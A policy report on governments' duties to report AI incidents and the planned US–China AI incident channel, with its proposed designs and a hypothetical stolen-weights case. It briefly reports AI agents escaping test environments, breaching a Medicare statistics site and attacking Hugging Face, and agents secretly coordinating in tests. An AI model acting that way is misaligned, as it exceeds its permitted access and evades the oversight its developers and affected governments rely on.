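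The duty to report would have to cover unreleased models. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for developers to report incidents that arise "after deployment". That would cover faults in released products, but it might well have excluded the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, because OpenAI was still training or testing the models involved. The discoveries in cryptography also came from tests of unreleased models, and they were not incidents in the usual sense, because nothing had gone wrong.

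### Secrets, lawsuits and unfixed flaws

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to resist compulsory sharing. A full report on how a model escaped its test environment may reveal how the company trains and evaluates its models, which competitors would like to know. If governments pass reports to each other, a developer also has to trust the security and motives of every recipient. An American company might accept a duty to report to the US government but still object to the Chinese government receiving a copy.

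Much of this concern is about the technical explanation, but a first warning needs little technical detail. Services Australia needed to know which site the model had entered, when, and what it might have taken, not the model's weights or training data. A reporting duty could require a brief notice to the affected government within days and a fuller technical account later to an office that can keep secrets.

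The danger of lawsuits is harder to remove. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Australia is considering a new offence of "failure to prevent" such events, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A company that expects prosecutors to read its report will ask lawyers to approve every sentence, which delays the report and tends to remove the most useful admissions.

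Complete immunity would go too far, since a careless developer could escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it promptly. Other fields have found compromises. A 2022 American law on cyber incidents bars courts from using a company's report as evidence, but prosecutors can still investigate the underlying facts. In American aviation, pilots who quickly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. An AI law could likewise protect the report without excusing the conduct, and punish late reporting more heavily than the incident itself.

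The recommendations in Australia's review are meant to combine pressure on frontier AI companies with closer ties to them. They include staff exchanges with the companies and more company research in Australia, partly to increase the government's influence over them. Such continuous exchange might have given OpenAI a better point of contact than a public inbox. It could also make officials reluctant to punish a company whose investment they had sought.

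Reports about unfixed flaws carry a different risk, because each new recipient could leak the details and a central database of them would be an obvious target for spies. One way to limit this risk, used in the December disclosure, is to tell people what to do but keep the method secret. That worked partly because the new standards were ready. Where there is no fix, a government may only be able to disconnect a system or watch it more closely, and telling dozens of other governments may add more danger than protection.

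A broad duty could also send officials more reports than they can handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million were reportable, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports, most of them about behaviour that the company had contained. Requiring urgent notices only when a model reached somebody else's systems would remove most of these reports. It would also miss some early signs of trouble, such as agents secretly coordinating inside a test, so developers might have to include those in a regular summary instead.

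## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, but neither country signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by President Xi Jinping to Washington, the two governments separately agreed with each other to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. They have not yet explained how the channel will work.

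### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a national security issue, while China saw them more as a way to stabilize the overall relationship. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology.

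In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise included no way to verify it and required little change from either government, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision.

The formal talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. In May 2026, President Donald Trump visited Beijing, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed on a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that discussions on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups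 would probably begin within four to eight weeks, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

The first exchange that China reported came about four months after the summit. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held it in the United States in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent said they would meet again in Shenzhen, China, in November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the plans included an emergency hotline and an attempt to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control.

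Discussing AI within the trade talks gave it the attention of senior officials who were already meeting regularly. But it also meant that either side might use AI as leverage in negotiations over tariffs.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Each government published its own version of the September agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American clause, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the Chinese one.

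| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The countries agreed to establish it | The countries agree to establish it |

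The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, although researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry did not use it. The difference probably matters little as long as everyone knows that the words mean the same thing, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary AI agent was not a superintelligence.

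The Chinese text also mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, interprets these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

### What happened in November

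On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, and the two countries would create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command.

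Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

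That goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but Bessent's wording varied between "any military decisions" and a "major military operation". A drone that fires at one soldier without an operator's approval would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one.

There seems to be no public report that the separate AI session took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session. Either way, the governments do not appear to have announced any rules for the incident channel.

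### What the governments have not published

The September agreement left much unsettled. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to work on the specifics in November. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, they still had to decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should follow if a government failed to report. They would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.

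A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments also haven't said whether a government that receives an alert must reply.

The nearest thing to a trigger for warnings is Bessent's statement that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This lets each government send a warning but doesn't necessarily require it to. It also leaves out incidents that the other side notices first. Swedish engineers were the first outside the Soviet Union to raise the alarm about Chernobyl, and Chinese engineers might likewise be the first to notice an American model on a Chinese network.

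The facts about an incident will usually come from a company, and its staff can't pass on the right ones unless they know what the governments consider serious. Some details can reasonably stay secret, such as the channel's telephone number, which would invite hoaxes if published. The original Moscow hotline had no rule for when to use it either, but heads of government used it and could decide for themselves what deserved a message. A duty officer who receives a company's report needs a rule for deciding whether to alert the other government.

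### A narrow channel in regular use

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published the most detailed proposals for filling these gaps. Elmgren and Koh of IAPS set out a provisional design soon after the Beijing summit. They count an event as an AI incident only if it endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse would not qualify. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't either, since it put nobody in danger.

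The channel would carry technical facts about dangers that neither government wants, such as a malfunction, an agent that its developer can't control, or a theft by criminals. Officials would not use it to accuse each other, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. If one government had clearly attacked the other, they would deal with that outside this channel.

Sending a notice would be voluntary. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because reporting suggests a legal duty. Governments can agree on a voluntary channel more easily, but it does nothing to make them admit embarrassing accidents. Yuyuan Tantian's report suggests that at least some people in China want consequences for a government that fails to report.

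Elmgren and Koh would place the channel in civilian agencies, because they expect military links to suffer first when relations worsen. The State Department could lead on the American side, since it already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models under agreements with the main American developers, would supply the expertise. China's foreign ministry could be the State Department's counterpart, with technical help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The regulator might lead instead, so that an alert would reach engineers without first going up to political leaders. That might help with the slow authorisation that appears to have delayed earlier American calls to Beijing.

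They also want officials to exchange routine messages when nothing is wrong. The existing links between the two countries lack AI specialists and agreed procedures for AI.

The channel would have three tiers of use, each with its own conditions and procedure. The preview of the IAPS research does not list the tiers, but Elmgren and Koh draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Its issue brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) separates continuous information sharing, which depends on relationships, from incident reporting, which begins with a defined event and usually goes one way, to an authority. It treats incident response as a third activity. The channel could follow the same pattern, with routine exchanges between incidents, a formal notice when an incident meets the definition, and direct contact between engineers when both countries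 need to act.

### A standing dialogue, a hotline or shared tests

Officials would need somewhere to work out these rules. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also published by IAPS, propose a standing dialogue with four functions:

- Agree on shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
- Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
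- Set procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
- Consult after an incident and review what happened.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Reviewing incidents afterward is probably the easiest function for governments to neglect, but it would let them correct a definition that had kept them from sending an important warning.

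Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep up such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. China cancelled meetings under the agreement in 2022, so it is better evidence that routine talks can last for decades than that they will continue during a crisis.

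The standing dialogue would also cover military networks, while Elmgren and Koh want civilians to run the incident channel. The two ideas are compatible if the armed forces keep separate lines for accidents with drones and other weapons. However, when an AI agent attacks a network, officials may not know at first whether the attack is a civilian accident or a military operation.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has published a proposal for a dedicated hotline. The governments could set one up quickly, which is its main attraction, but they would still have to decide who answers it and what warrants a call.

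Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, propose that the two governments start by comparing their methods for testing models. Doing this on a public model would require neither government to reveal much, and it would help them agree on what "serious" means. Without that agreement, an American warning that a model had become dangerous might mean little to a Chinese engineer who tested models differently. Caixin contributor Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

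Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends similarly modest aims. Technical experts from the main agencies would meet often to share research and plans on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, without bargaining over concessions. This seems a realistic way to build a dialogue, but it could take years. A basic contact line shouldn't wait for it, because an accident could happen first.

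### Stolen weights in an invented incident

Suppose criminals copy the weights of an American company's unreleased model, which is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Elmgren and Koh cite this general kind of theft as one reason to have a channel. The example below uses their definition and their suggested pair of hosts, and assumes the two governments have already agreed on a standard form.

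On Monday morning, the company discovers the theft and calls CAISI, whose staff it knows from earlier tests. The warning depends on the company choosing to call, because the law may not require it to. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites California's rule on reporting stolen weights, but that rule applies only once a theft has led to harm.

CAISI's engineers now have to decide whether the theft meets the agreed definition of an incident. On Monday it may not, because the thieves have not used the model and nobody can say that life or property is in danger. By Wednesday, copies are on file-sharing sites in a dozen countries and somebody has used one to lock hospital computers in Chicago and Guangzhou, so the definition clearly applies.

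The State Department sends the form to Beijing. The form gives the date of the theft, digital fingerprints that identify the stolen files, a short description of what the model does well, and the steps that have slowed its attacks. It includes no guess about who stole the weights. A duty officer at the Chinese foreign ministry confirms that the form has arrived and passes it to the Cyberspace Administration, whose engineers ask Chinese websites to remove the files and warn other hospitals. That night, the American and Chinese engineers compare what they have found.

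A notice sent through the channel gives some hospitals a few hours to prepare, though it can't get the weights back, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep a private copy. The notice also gives Chinese investigators who find an American model on a hospital's network a reason to consider whether it was stolen before they conclude that the United States has attacked them.

The example also exposes three weaknesses in the design. First, Washington might have suspected the Chinese state of the theft from the start. The IAPS design excludes only clearly hostile acts by a state from the channel, so US officials would have to send Beijing the facts before they knew who was responsible. They would be reluctant to do so if they suspected Beijing.

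Timing is another difficulty, because Washington had the most reason to withhold the warning when it would have been most useful. A notice on Monday would have given Chinese hospitals two more days, but the fingerprints might also have helped a Chinese company or intelligence agency to find the weights. By Wednesday, anyone could find the weights, so sharing the fingerprints carried much less risk.

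Finally, China would not have to reply. If the duty officer had read the form and stayed silent, the Americans would not have known whether the warning had reached anyone who could use it. Requiring China to acknowledge receipt within an hour would fix this without making it reveal anything or take a position.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* objects more broadly that an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agency can test models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but they would set up the channel while governments improve them. Their argument for starting early is sound, because the channel costs little to set up but takes time. However, it would not have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner.

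### Would Beijing believe an American alert?

An alert could cause the panic it was meant to prevent. A Chinese officer who is told that an American model is loose on Chinese networks may take the message as a threat or an admission of an attack. An agreed form for alerts makes this less likely, because the officer will have seen it many times in months without an incident and will know that it is used to report the facts of an accident.

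Deception is harder to deal with. A government that had launched an AI attack could call it an accident to delay the response. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that an AI incident at a power company was a deliberate attack, and Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. If an attacker would be just as likely to send that message as an honest government, the message is no evidence either way, and the chance is still 20%.

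The message might also list the servers the model is using and explain how to block it. If an honest government would send those details in 80% of accidents, and an attacker in only 10% of attacks, the chance that the attack is deliberate falls to about 3% (0.02 divided by 0.66). These figures are invented, but they illustrate that an alert is persuasive only if it contains something a deceiver would not want to send. Details that help the recipient stop the damage are the best candidates because the recipient can check them quickly.

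### What an alert gives away

The details that make an alert believable may also reveal what a model can do. In the stolen-weights example, Washington has to tell its main rival that an American company has a model that is very good at breaking into networks.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that the talks can give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to disclose less. Bessent has meanwhile urged American developers to keep their lead, which he describes as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

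Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to the technical facts of an incident, so that neither country gains a one-sided advantage. This could work for a malfunction, where the sender can describe the behaviour without explaining how it built the model. It would be less useful for a discovery that is valuable because others don't know about it, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found. There is no public sign that Washington told Beijing about these weaknesses before the companies' announcement, and they would not have counted as an incident under the IAPS definition, since no AI system had gone wrong.

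Even so, companies sometimes use the other country's technology to respond to AI incidents. According to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to contain the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July, because the safeguards on closed American models hindered its response.

### When relations worsen

China has often refused American calls during political quarrels, and it could do the same with the AI dialogue. In the summer of 2026, the analyst Paul Triolo warned in a CTV News report that retaliation between the two countries could sink both the dialogue and the September summit. At the time, Beijing was considering whether to restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models.

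The dialogue survived, and the leaders also met as planned in November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. But relations were unusually friendly at the time. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could still strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when the future of their tariff truce may be at stake.

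Civilian control may protect the channel less than Elmgren and Koh hope. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and illegal drugs as well as military talks. The American and Russian risk reduction centres, though, kept exchanging notices during the war in Ukraine. Both governments were long used to those notices and had their own reasons to want them.

Elmgren and Koh likewise rely mainly on shared interest. They worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, and think the best safeguard is for both governments to fear AI accidents about equally. They see signs that this is happening. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have changed the US administration's approach, and an executive order to strengthen oversight of frontier models followed. In China, Xi has warned of losing control of technology, and the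 government's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

These signs suggest that both governments want to be able to respond to an accident at home, but they are weaker evidence that either would warn the other about one. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com. A promise to keep answering incident notices even when other talks stop would be a better test of shared interest, because it would become hard to keep only when the two governments had a serious quarrel.

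### Countries outside the channel

The September agreement covers only the United States and China, but models made in either country can cause damage anywhere. Australia would not have learned of the intrusion into its Medicare statistics site from an alert sent by Washington to Beijing. In the hypothetical theft, hospitals in the other countries where copies appeared would depend on one of the two governments to pass the warning on.

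Elmgren and Koh prefer to limit the channel to the United States and China because the two countries lead in frontier AI, and because adding more governments would bring more political agendas and make coordination harder. They would leave room for others to join later. Yuyuan Tantian's report also calls for more countries to have a voice in discussions about AI, but as a matter for wider diplomacy, separate from the incident notices.

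The slow talks on autonomous weapons suggest there are good reasons to start with only two countries. But Washington and Beijing could get used to learning of dangers first and deciding who else should hear about them. They could avoid this without admitting new members by promising that whoever sends an alert will also warn any other country known to be at risk. The 1986 nuclear accident convention already requires something similar. These warnings would need to include only the facts that help other governments protect themselves, so the United States and China could keep the rest of their exchange private.
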